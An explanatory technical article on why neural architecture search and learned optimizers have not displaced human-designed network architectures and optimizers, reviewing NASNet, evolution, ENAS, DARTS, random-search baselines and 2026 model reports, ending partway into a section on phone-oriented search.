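# Why neural architecture search and learned optimizers have not displaced human-designed architectures

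## What architectures and optimizers are, and why they were expected to be learned

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from data. Training cannot start without an architecture and an optimizer, and people have normally supplied both. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which specifies the operations it applies, their order and their sizes. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients (measurements of how the network's error responds to each weight) into changes to the weights.

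For about a decade, researchers have tried to automate the choice of architecture and optimizer. Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically searches a defined set of architectures for one that scores best on a chosen measure. A learned optimizer's update rule is a small neural network, which researchers train on many training runs. Many in the field expected these methods to take over because learning had displaced hand-written rules elsewhere in machine learning. As of late 2026 they have not, at least in the strong models whose designs are public.

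### The Transformer block

Most large language models descend from the Transformer, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but different weights. Each block contains two sublayers.

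The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It multiplies the matrix of token vectors $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function converts each row of scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and the output for a token is the average of the value vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's vector separately with a small network of its own. Around both sublayers sit a residual connection, which adds a sublayer's output to its input instead of replacing it, and a normalization step, which keeps the size of the vectors in range.

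This plan leaves many details open. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The one with 32 billion parameters (weights) has 64 layers, token vectors of 5,120 numbers and 64 query heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The team did not search for these figures. It took the depth, width and head configuration of three of its models from Qwen3, an earlier Alibaba model family, as established baselines.

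### The optimizer and the learning-rate schedule

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient $g_t$ is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight at step $t$. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. AdamW refines this rule. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published its parent, Adam, in 2014, and Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter changed one term in 2017. For each weight separately, AdamW computes

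$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t , \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 ,$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} + \lambda w_t\right), \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} .$$

The quantity $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old values fade from these averages. Both averages start at zero, and the versions with hats correct for the resulting bias. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ makes the steps similar in size for weights with persistently large gradients and weights with persistently small ones. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight toward zero with strength $\lambda$. Loshchilov and Hutter took this term out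 of the gradient so that the division no longer affects it.

All six models in *K2-Horizon* use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, uses the same values for the weights it trains with AdamW. The learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ interact. Each step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the influence of an old update fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With the K2 team's settings for its 32-billion-parameter model ($\eta = 1.5\times10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 0.06$), this is about 111,000 steps, a tenth of the 1.1-million-step run. The team tunes this fraction instead of choosing $\lambda$ on its own.

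The subscript on $\eta_t$ stands for the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of weight updates rises and falls over a run. For its smaller V4 model, DeepSeek raised the rate linearly over the first 2,000 steps, held it at $2.7\times10^{-4}$ for most of training, and near the end lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. For all but its smallest model, the K2 team kept the rate at its peak until pre-training ended, averaged the last few saved copies of the weights as a substitute for lowering the rate, and lowered it only in the next stage of training.

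The training recipe is everything chosen for a run besides the architecture and data: the optimizer, schedule, data augmentation and regularization. Its effects are easy to confuse with the architecture's. If a new architecture beats an old one but was trained with a different recipe, the comparison does not show which change produced the gain.

### How automated methods replace these choices

A neural architecture search has three parts. The first is the search space, the set of possible candidates, which people usually define. Even a modest space is too big to search exhaustively, since 20 layers with five options each give about 95 trillion networks. The second is the search strategy, which determines which candidates to try. It may sample at random, mutate the best candidates so far, as evolution does, or use reinforcement learning to train a second network to propose high-scoring candidates.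 The third is the scoring method. Fully training every candidate is the most faithful method, but it requires the most computation. Two methods that require less are scoring candidates on a proxy task, a smaller substitute for the target task, and weight sharing, in which one large network contains all the candidates and they use its weights, so none needs separate training.

A learned optimizer replaces the term $\eta\,g_t$ with the output of a small network, $U(g_t, \ldots; \theta)$, with its own weights $\theta$. Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains an ordinary network for $N$ steps. In the outer loop, called meta-training, researchers measure the result, for example the final loss, adjust $\theta$ to improve it, and repeat this over many different tasks. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) did this at a far larger scale than any earlier work.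 Researchers hope that the finished optimizer will also work on tasks, model sizes and run lengths absent from its meta-training, which is called meta-generalization.

### The expected crossover

The crossover is the point at which a learned or searched component outperforms the hand-designed one in practice. Jeff Dean, then head of the research group Google Brain, gave an economic reason to want it in a 2018 talk (Hart, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*, 2018). He guessed that 10,000 organizations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had suitable data. Because experts were scarce, he proposed supplying data and a great deal of computation instead, so that "you don't need the machine learning expert to solve a new problem". NAS was one way to do this. A person who runs 50 experiments has to study the results before choosing the next batch, and a program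 can automate that step. Dean added that this requires a good measure of what one really cares about. When Google announced its AutoML service, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be designing networks for their own needs.

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made the broader argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, that methods built on human knowledge help at first and then plateau, and that methods that can use more computation eventually outperform them. He named two such methods, search and learning. His first example was chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997 after most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. He also cited speech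 recognition, where statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and other features.

Sutton's essay is often cited in support of automated design, but it supports it less directly than it seems to. Sutton did not discuss architecture search or optimizers, and the networks that won in his vision example still relied on a human design, since people had built in the convolution operation. He closes by asking for systems that capture the world's complexity for themselves: "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". But he was warning against building in knowledge of a particular domain, such as phonemes or chess positions. A Transformer contains very little such knowledge, so one could just as well count it among the general methods that win by making use of more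 computation.

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019), then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, applied the historical pattern to architectures and learning algorithms. He wrote that computer vision researchers had first programmed whole systems by hand, then designed features by hand and let an algorithm learn how to use them, and from about 2012 had systems learn everything from data. Networks found by architecture search had just set records on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images, and Clune concluded that, at some point over the next years or decades, "searching for architectures will replace the hand-designing of architectures". He expected learning algorithms to follow. His list of parts that an algorithm might discover includes skip connections, normalization layers, learning-rate schedules and optimizers such as Adam.

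Clune hedged this forecast, though later citations tend to omit the hedges. He expected hand-built systems to perform better in the near to middle term, and said he was highly uncertain about which approach would reach general AI first. Because the forecast spans decades, the state of the field in 2026 cannot refute it, but it can count against the reasons given for it.

By 2022, Metz and colleagues had applied the same comparison to optimizers, noting that learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in many domains but models were still trained with hand-designed optimizers. They also listed loss functions, regularizers and training curricula, and predicted that, as computation and data grow, "meta-learned algorithms will replace all of these hand-designed components".

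Clune and the VeLO team both rely on the analogy with features, but the analogy has a weakness. A network learns its features by gradient descent within a single training run, and every step corrects every weight, whereas a run yields only one score for an architecture, or for a setting of a learned optimizer if the measure is the final loss. Metz and colleagues estimated that learned optimizers require around 100 million times the computation of most supervised learning. Clune granted that architecture search took a lot of computation, but replied that training deep networks had too in 2010. That reply has some merit, but when computation gets cheaper, laboratories tend to train larger models, so a full-size trial of one candidate still takes about as large a share of the budget.

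### What strong models consist of in late 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe Transformers with modified parts. The commonest modification is the mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces a block's feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. A small router selects a few of them for each token and adds up their outputs:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}(x)} p_i(x)\, E_i(x) ,$$

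where $\mathcal{K}(x)$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i$ is one expert and $p_i$ its share. The number of weights can then grow much faster than the computation per token. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* activates 8 of 192 such experts for each token, and the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* activates 6 of 384, so that 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters do work on any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives 16 of 896.

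Attention has changed more. The computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length, because it scores every pair of tokens, and models now accept texts of a million tokens. DeepSeek keeps attention but applies it to fewer stored keys and values. Some layers of V4 compress them to a quarter of their number and then use only the highest-scoring ones, while others compress them to 1/128. A smaller successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses a new version of the first method in 38 of its 40 layers.

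Other teams mix full attention with linear attention, whose cost grows only in proportion to length. A linear-attention layer does not store every earlier token. It keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it token by token. In the variant called Gated DeltaNet, the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\left(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top} ,$$

with key $k_t$ and value $v_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$ (between 0 and 1) fades old content. The bracket is the difference between the new value and the value that the matrix already returns for that key, so the layer writes only a correction, with strength $\beta_t$ (which is unrelated to AdamW's constants). The price is that a matrix of fixed size cannot reproduce every earlier token exactly. Alibaba's Qwen Team, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), therefore places one full-attention layer after every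 three Gated DeltaNet layers. Moonshot arrived at nearly the same ratio. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of a related linear attention and 24 of full attention.

The Qwen team chose its hybrid by a comparison that resembles a very small architecture search. People picked three candidate architectures, and the team trained a 25-billion-parameter model of each on equal amounts of text. Averaged over nine benchmarks, full attention alone scored 49.9, a hybrid with attention limited to a window of 128 tokens scored 51.2, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 53.8.

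Whether such hybrids are still Transformers is partly a matter of labels. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classes Kimi K3 as a mixture-of-experts transformer although three quarters of its layers use linear attention. The label doesn't matter here because people designed the replacements too. One small exception to human design is Swish, a curve used in the feed-forward layers of the K2 and DeepSeek models. Google researchers found it by automated search in 2017, though others had already proposed it by hand.

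People designed the optimizers too. The K2 models were trained with AdamW, and the DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot models were trained with a newer rule called Muon, although the DeepSeek and Qwen models used AdamW for some weights.

All this concerns only disclosed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about the architectures and optimizers of their best systems, and Moonshot AI itself placed Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. A closed laboratory could be using a searched architecture or a learned optimizer without outsiders knowing. *K2-Horizon* notes that most open releases also come without the data and decisions behind them.

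### Three explanations to test

The most obvious possible explanation for why searched designs have not overtaken human ones is the amount of compute that search requires. If each trial is a training run, a search can run only a few trials or only small ones, and a handful of experienced people may do better with the same compute. If this explanation is right, searched designs should start to win wherever someone greatly reduces the compute that search needs.

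A second possibility is that gains found on small models or short runs do not carry over to larger models or longer runs. Reducing the compute needed for search would not fix this. Human designers face the same difficulty. The K2 team found that the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so its smallest model has a rate nearly six times that of its largest. A rate tuned on the small model would have been far too high for the large one. Some differences also appear only late in training. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, versions with and without position information in the full-attention layers looked almost the same throughout pre-training, but after the later stages the version without it was much more prone to generating text endlessly. A search that scored candidates by pre-training results would have found little difference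 between them.

Benchmark overfitting would instead produce a gain that vanishes in another test setting even at the same scale, because the gain came from fitting the original setting or the noise in it. Any process that tries many candidates and keeps the top scorer runs this risk, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Clune called ImageNet "over-optimized" in the same passage that cited a searched network's record on it as evidence for the trend. A mild version of the problem appears in the K2 team's tests of batch size, the amount of text per training step. Halving the batch cut one small model's final training loss by 5.1 percent, but the same model did 0.1 percent worse on held-out text. Two other models still improved on held-out text, by 1.1 and 0.4 percent.

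The explanations can also compound. Because a search takes so much compute, researchers are pushed toward small proxy tasks, where they can run thousands of trials. A gain found on a small task then has to hold across a larger increase in scale before it helps a large model.

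## Searching for image-recognition networks, from NASNet to DARTS

Architecture search had its first successes in image recognition, and researchers have tested its results more thoroughly there than anywhere else. Most of this work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The candidates were convolutional networks, whose layers slide small learned filters across an image. Between 2016 and 2018, the compute needed for a search fell from tens of thousands of GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor) to less than one. The period is therefore a partial test of the idea that a lack of compute was limiting search.

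### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, treated an architecture as a string of choices. A second network, the controller, writes the string. For each layer it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers that feed into this one. The program then builds the network, trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. A reward $R$ based on that accuracy trains the controller. Because the reward has no gradient with respect to the choices, Zoph and Le used an estimate called REINFORCE:

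$$\nabla_{\theta} J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b) .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $J$ for the expected reward, $m$ for the number of architectures in a batch, $a_t$ for the choices and $b$ for a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to a better network than usual become more likely, and the others less likely.

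Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time, each on its own GPU, and 12,800 in all. The best design, enlarged with more filters, had a test error of 3.65 percent. DenseNet-BC, a hand-designed network with fewer weights, had already reached 3.46 percent. Reports of how long the search took differ. Zoph's next paper gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) gives two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days.

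ImageNet, with 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes, was too big for this kind of search. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a part they could reuse. They fixed the overall layout by hand as a stack of repeated modules called cells. The controller designed only two cells, a normal cell that keeps the height and width of its input and a reduction cell that halves them. Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and contains five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. The 13 available operations, all common in hand-designed networks, included convolutions, pooling (which replaces a small patch with its average or maximum) and the identity, or skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged.

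The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. To build a network for ImageNet, the team stacked more copies of the best cell, NASNet-A, widened them and trained the network from scratch. It classified 82.7 percent of test images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network then unpublished, matched that accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with NASNet's 23.8 billion. A small NASNet for phones reached 74.0 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for the best hand-designed network that used similar computation. A design found on tiny images therefore worked at a larger scale, which is evidence against any blanket claim that gains from search fail to transfer.

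*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution. The search program maintains a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate one with a small random change, such as a rewired input or a different operation, and trains the copy. It then discards the oldest network instead of the worst. Real and colleagues suggest that this guards against luck, because a network that scored well by chance is soon discarded, and its architecture survives only if copies of it also score well when trained afresh.

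The team ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same code for training and evaluation. Each run scored 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution improved fastest at first, reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search. On ImageNet, the evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8 percent accuracy at about NASNet's size. It set a record of 83.9 percent only after the team enlarged it more than fivefold, to 469 million parameters.

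### Weight sharing

These searches trained every candidate and then discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps them. ENAS places every allowed operation and connection in one large graph, and each candidate is a part of that graph. An operation at a given position has a single set of weights, which all candidates that include it share.

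Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed and samples an architecture for each batch of images, and gradient descent updates the shared weights that this architecture uses. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller samples architectures and learns from their validation accuracy. After training, the program samples several architectures, scores each on one batch of validation images and trains only the best from scratch. The search for cells took 0.45 days on one GPU.

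Sharing weights saves computation but makes the scores less accurate, because different candidates pull the same weights in different directions. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure has no guarantee of converging and that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance during the search. This would do no harm if the shared weights still ranked the candidates correctly.

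### DARTS: search by gradient descent

ENAS still samples one discrete architecture at a time. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice continuous, so that gradient descent could improve the architecture along with the weights. A DARTS cell is a graph whose nodes hold intermediate results and whose edges apply operations to them. During the search, each edge applies all eight candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs:

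$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o\in\mathcal O} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})} .$$

The set $\mathcal O$ contains four convolutions, two kinds of pooling, the skip connection and a "zero" operation that means no connection. Each edge has its own numbers $\alpha_o$, and the softmax turns them into shares $p_o$. All the $\alpha$ together describe the architecture, and $w$ stands for the ordinary weights. The search is then a problem on two levels:

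$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha) .$$

The weights should minimize the loss on training images, and the shares should minimize the loss on separate validation images, given those weights. When Liu and colleagues instead optimized both on the same pooled data, one version ended with 4.16 percent error, worse than random search.

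Finding $w^*(\alpha)$ exactly would mean training a network to the end for every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS replaces it with a single training step, $w' = w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$, where $\xi$ is a step size. By the chain rule, the gradient for the architecture becomes

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha)\;-\;\xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)\,\nabla_{w'}\mathcal L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha) .$$

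The second term accounts for how a change in the architecture alters the next training step. Calculating it directly takes a lot of computation, so the program estimates it from gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. Setting $\xi=0$ drops the term and speeds up the search, but the resulting cells are worse, with an error of 3.00 percent rather than 2.76 percent.

After the search, DARTS rounds the result to a discrete architecture by keeping only the strongest operation other than "zero" on each edge and the two strongest incoming edges at each node. The search uses a small network of 8 cells, whereas the final network has 20 and starts from new random weights.

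Rounding is the weak point, because the search lowers the loss of the mixture and not of the network that comes out of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this gap. A common failure is a drift toward skip connections, which produces cells with too few trainable operations to perform well. The formula for the mixture helps to explain the drift. With the weights held fixed, differentiating the softmax gives, for one edge,

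$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \alpha_o} = p_o\left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \bar o},\; o(x)-\bar o(x)\right\rangle .$$

An operation therefore gains share when moving the mixture toward its output would lower the validation loss. A skip connection has no weights to train, so it passes on a usable signal from the first step. The convolutions start with random filters, and the search compares them before they are fully trained. A skip connection beside a convolution also acts as a residual connection, which makes the whole mixture easier to train. This increases its share, and rounding may then keep the skip connection and delete the convolution it was helping to train.

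Several later methods try to fix this. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), known as P-DARTS, deepens the search network in stages and drops the weakest operations at each stage, so that by the end of the search it resembles the final network. Its official code also includes a human-imposed limit of two skip connections per cell. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) and *Λ-DARTS* (2022) look for more general ways to keep the search from failing.

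| Method | How it searches | Search cost in GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error without cutout | With cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller (2016) | reinforcement learning | 11,200 to 22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning on cells | 2,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | evolution on cells | 3,150 | 3.34% | 3.12% |
| ENAS | shared weights and a controller | 0.45 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
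| DARTS | shared weights and gradient descent | 4 | – | 2.76% |

Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. The AmoebaNet-A figure with cutout comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained the cell with their own code.

The GPU time needed for a search fell about 50,000-fold in two years, by the higher estimate for the first search. Faster chips account for part of this, and the smallest figure leaves out repeated runs. Liu and colleagues ran ENAS eight times, which took 4 GPU-days, to choose a cell with 2.91 percent error. Still, anyone with one good graphics card could now run a search. If GPU time had been the only obstacle, searched architectures should have outperformed human-designed ones at this point. This is an imperfect test, because weight sharing reduced GPU time but made the scores less reliable.

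### Comparisons with random architectures

A search strategy is useful only if it beats chance within the same search space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes two random baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it. Random search draws many, scores them and keeps the best, and it should get as much computing time as the method under test. The early papers on search methods that needed little computation used weak baselines. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random pair of cells, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random architectures, which had 3.29 percent error.

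Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, built two stronger baselines in the DARTS search space. One was random search with early stopping. Every architecture trained for one epoch, the best quarter trained for four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. This let them try more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days, and the best had 3.03 percent error. The other shared weights as ENAS does but had no controller. Each batch of images trained a randomly drawn architecture, and they then used the shared weights to score thousands of other random architectures. The best cell from this search averaged 2.85 percent error over ten training runs. Their own run of DARTS, with about the same total compute, averaged 2.78 percent. The difference of 0.07 percentage points was smaller than the variation between training runs of the same cell.

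This comparison also has weaknesses. Li and Talwalkar tuned their random search, which had averaged 3.45 percent error over four trials with DARTS's default settings. Their winning cell also had 4.3 million parameters, against 3.3 million for DARTS. When they repeated the whole random search, the averages were between 2.85 and 3.00 percent. DARTS may therefore be slightly better than random search, but by much less than the original baseline suggested.

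They also found that the rankings changed with the length of training. Among the winners of four DARTS searches, the best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600. Liu and colleagues had chosen their published cell after 100 epochs. Nobody could repeat the DARTS or ENAS searches exactly, because the teams had not released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each pairing they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, all with that method's own training code. They then computed the relative improvement in average accuracy,

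$$RI = 100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{method}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}} .$$

In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. Only P-DARTS, which limits skip connections, beat the random architectures on all five datasets. ENAS did 0.01 percent better than random on CIFAR-10 and 3.44 percent worse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Yang and colleagues think the methods' settings may partly explain the results, because researchers had tuned most of them on CIFAR-10. In that case, the people who built the methods would have overfitted them to the benchmark, in addition to any overfitting by the searches themselves.

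The same team fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Their mean accuracy was 97.03 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23, and even the worst reached 96.18. DARTS's published result, 97.24 percent accuracy (2.76 percent error), is less than one standard deviation above that mean. Yang and colleagues also trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), so about a quarter of all pairs switched order. Changing the number of cells altered the ranking about as much, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places. A search that scores 8-cell networks to choose a 20-cell one therefore relies on an unreliable ranking, and weight sharing adds further errors.

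### Why random architectures do so well

Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues examined DARTS, ENAS and a third method in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019). According to Yang and colleagues, Yu's team found that experts had engineered the search spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture performs well.

Instead of using the usual search spaces, *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) built networks from random graphs, which were generated with classical methods from graph theory. Every node became the same kind of convolution, and the graphs were stacked in stages as in hand-designed networks. Three networks from the best generator scored 79.0 to 79.1 percent on ImageNet, against 77.1 for ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network that needs a similar amount of computation. Part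 of the gain may come from the type of convolution, since the random networks used a kind that takes less computation than ResNet-50's. But accuracy varied little among networks from the same generator and clearly differed between generators. Xie and colleagues concluded that most of the human knowledge is in the generator, meaning the full set of rules that produces candidates. On this view, automated search had moved the human design work from the network to the search space. NASNet's rules, for example, gave every cell five nodes with exactly two inputs each.

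In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of a good cell matter. The DARTS space contains about $10^{18}$ architectures. The team took the top 5 percent (2,589) of more than 50,000 architectures produced by more than ten search methods and by random sampling. They used a model that predicts accuracy to estimate how much replacing or rewiring each operation in these architectures would change accuracy on average. They then checked their main findings by training real networks.

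Most of the choices in this search space hardly mattered. Across 30 architectures, the team had to disable an average of six of the least important operations before accuracy fell significantly. Only three of the seven operation types appeared regularly in good normal cells: the skip connection and two separable convolutions, which need less computation than ordinary convolutions. Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference, although searching for it separately squares the number of candidates. Random cells that followed a few simple rules, based on patterns from hand-designed networks, matched or beat the best searched cells. Wan and colleagues estimated that almost 80 percent of recent papers proposing new search methods at three leading conferences reported major results in this space or close relatives, and about 60 percent used nothing else.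 Much of the field was therefore comparing search methods in a space where a better search could gain very little.

### How much came from the training recipe

On CIFAR-10, the training recipe contributed more to accuracy than the search did. Yang and colleagues sampled eight architectures at random from the DARTS search space and trained them under ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one with cutout, automated image augmentation, longer training and other additions. Accuracy was more than three percentage points higher with the most elaborate recipe than with the simplest. The largest gain from any search method on the same dataset was 0.69 points over the random average. This comparison slightly overstates the recipe's effect, because the most elaborate recipe also widened the network, which is a change of architecture. With that recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached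 98.15 percent, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

The NASNet results show the same effect. Adding cutout reduced the error of the small NASNet-A from 3.41 to 2.65 percent with no change to the cell. Among networks with 26 to 28 million parameters, the hand-designed Shake-Shake had a lower error than NASNet-A without cutout, 2.86 percent against 2.97. With cutout, NASNet-A had the lower error, 2.40 percent against 2.56. The code also made a difference. When Liu and colleagues retrained the small NASNet-A with cutout in their own framework, its error was 2.83 percent instead of 2.65.

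On ImageNet, the architecture probably accounts for more of the gain. NASNet beat published hand designs by 1.2 points, and Real and colleagues estimated that a regularization trick in its training recipe contributed 0.3. The rest is hard to attribute, because different teams had trained the rival networks with different recipes, and because people had designed the cell layout that NASNet shares with every random candidate in its search space. The large comparisons by Zoph and by Real do suggest that the search itself helped. In Zoph and colleagues' experiment, the best network from reinforcement learning beat the best from random search by more than one point on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of training.

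### The defense of search, and the field in 2026

Defenders of architecture search accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies less widely. *Neural Architecture Search* treats random search as a strong baseline mainly in highly engineered search spaces, where a large share of the candidates are good. Random search does much worse in large, varied spaces. Yang and colleagues themselves called for more expressive spaces that contain both good and bad networks, tests on several datasets, and results averaged over several seeds.

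The other response was better measurement. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) explains that differences in search spaces and training recipes had made fair comparison hard, and that benchmarks with both fixed were meant to solve this. The first large one, NAS-Bench-101, is a table of about 423,000 small architectures with their accuracies after training. Researchers can simulate a search by looking up results, and repeat it hundreds of times with almost no computation. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 architectures in this space reaches 93.66 percent accuracy on average, while the best architecture in the table reaches 94.18. A better search strategy can therefore gain up to about half a point, which can make it worth having but is a small improvement for finding the best of 423,000 designs. A table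 also covers only architectures that people have already decided to include.

Work on these methods continues, but DARTS is still the usual reference point. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) presents it as the solution to the heavy computation that discrete search requires. Newer systems use language models in the search. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a small language model proposes varied architectures until one passes a threshold, and a larger model then refines the best. Both models must build from predefined groups of components, so people still limit which architectures the search can find.

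*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also gives part of that job to a language model, which plans a search space of 10 to 20 slots with four to eight alternatives each, allowing between about a million and $10^{18}$ combinations. Evolution then searches this space with at most 160 evaluations, and the eight candidates that rank highest on a score that takes little compute are fully trained. A random-search variant draws its 16 starting architectures uniformly from the same space. Comparing the two methods can show whether evolution helps within the planner's space. If Xie and colleagues are right about where the knowledge lies, it matters more whether the planner can design a better space than people do. Testing that would require comparing whole search spaces under one training recipe.

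## Searching for networks that fit a phone

Architecture search was first used in products to design small networks for phones, and later to design language models that have to run on particular hardware. These networks must be fast as well as accurate. Engineers can measure a network's latency, the time it takes to process an input, by running it on the device.

The number of multiply-add operations in a network is a poor substitute for its measured speed on a phone. *MnasNet* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared a small NASNet with MobileNetV1, a hand-designed network for phones. NASNet needed 564 million operations per image and MobileNetV1 needed 575 million, but NASNet took 183 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 phone and MobileNetV1 took 113.

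### A reward that includes latency

Tan and colleagues, who worked at Google, kept NASNet's controller and changed the reward. For a network $m$ with accuracy $\mathrm{ACC}(m)$ and latency $\mathrm{LAT}(m)$, and a target latency $T$, the reward is

$$R(m) = \mathrm{ACC}(m)\times\left[\frac{\mathrm{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}, \qquad w=-0.07 .$$

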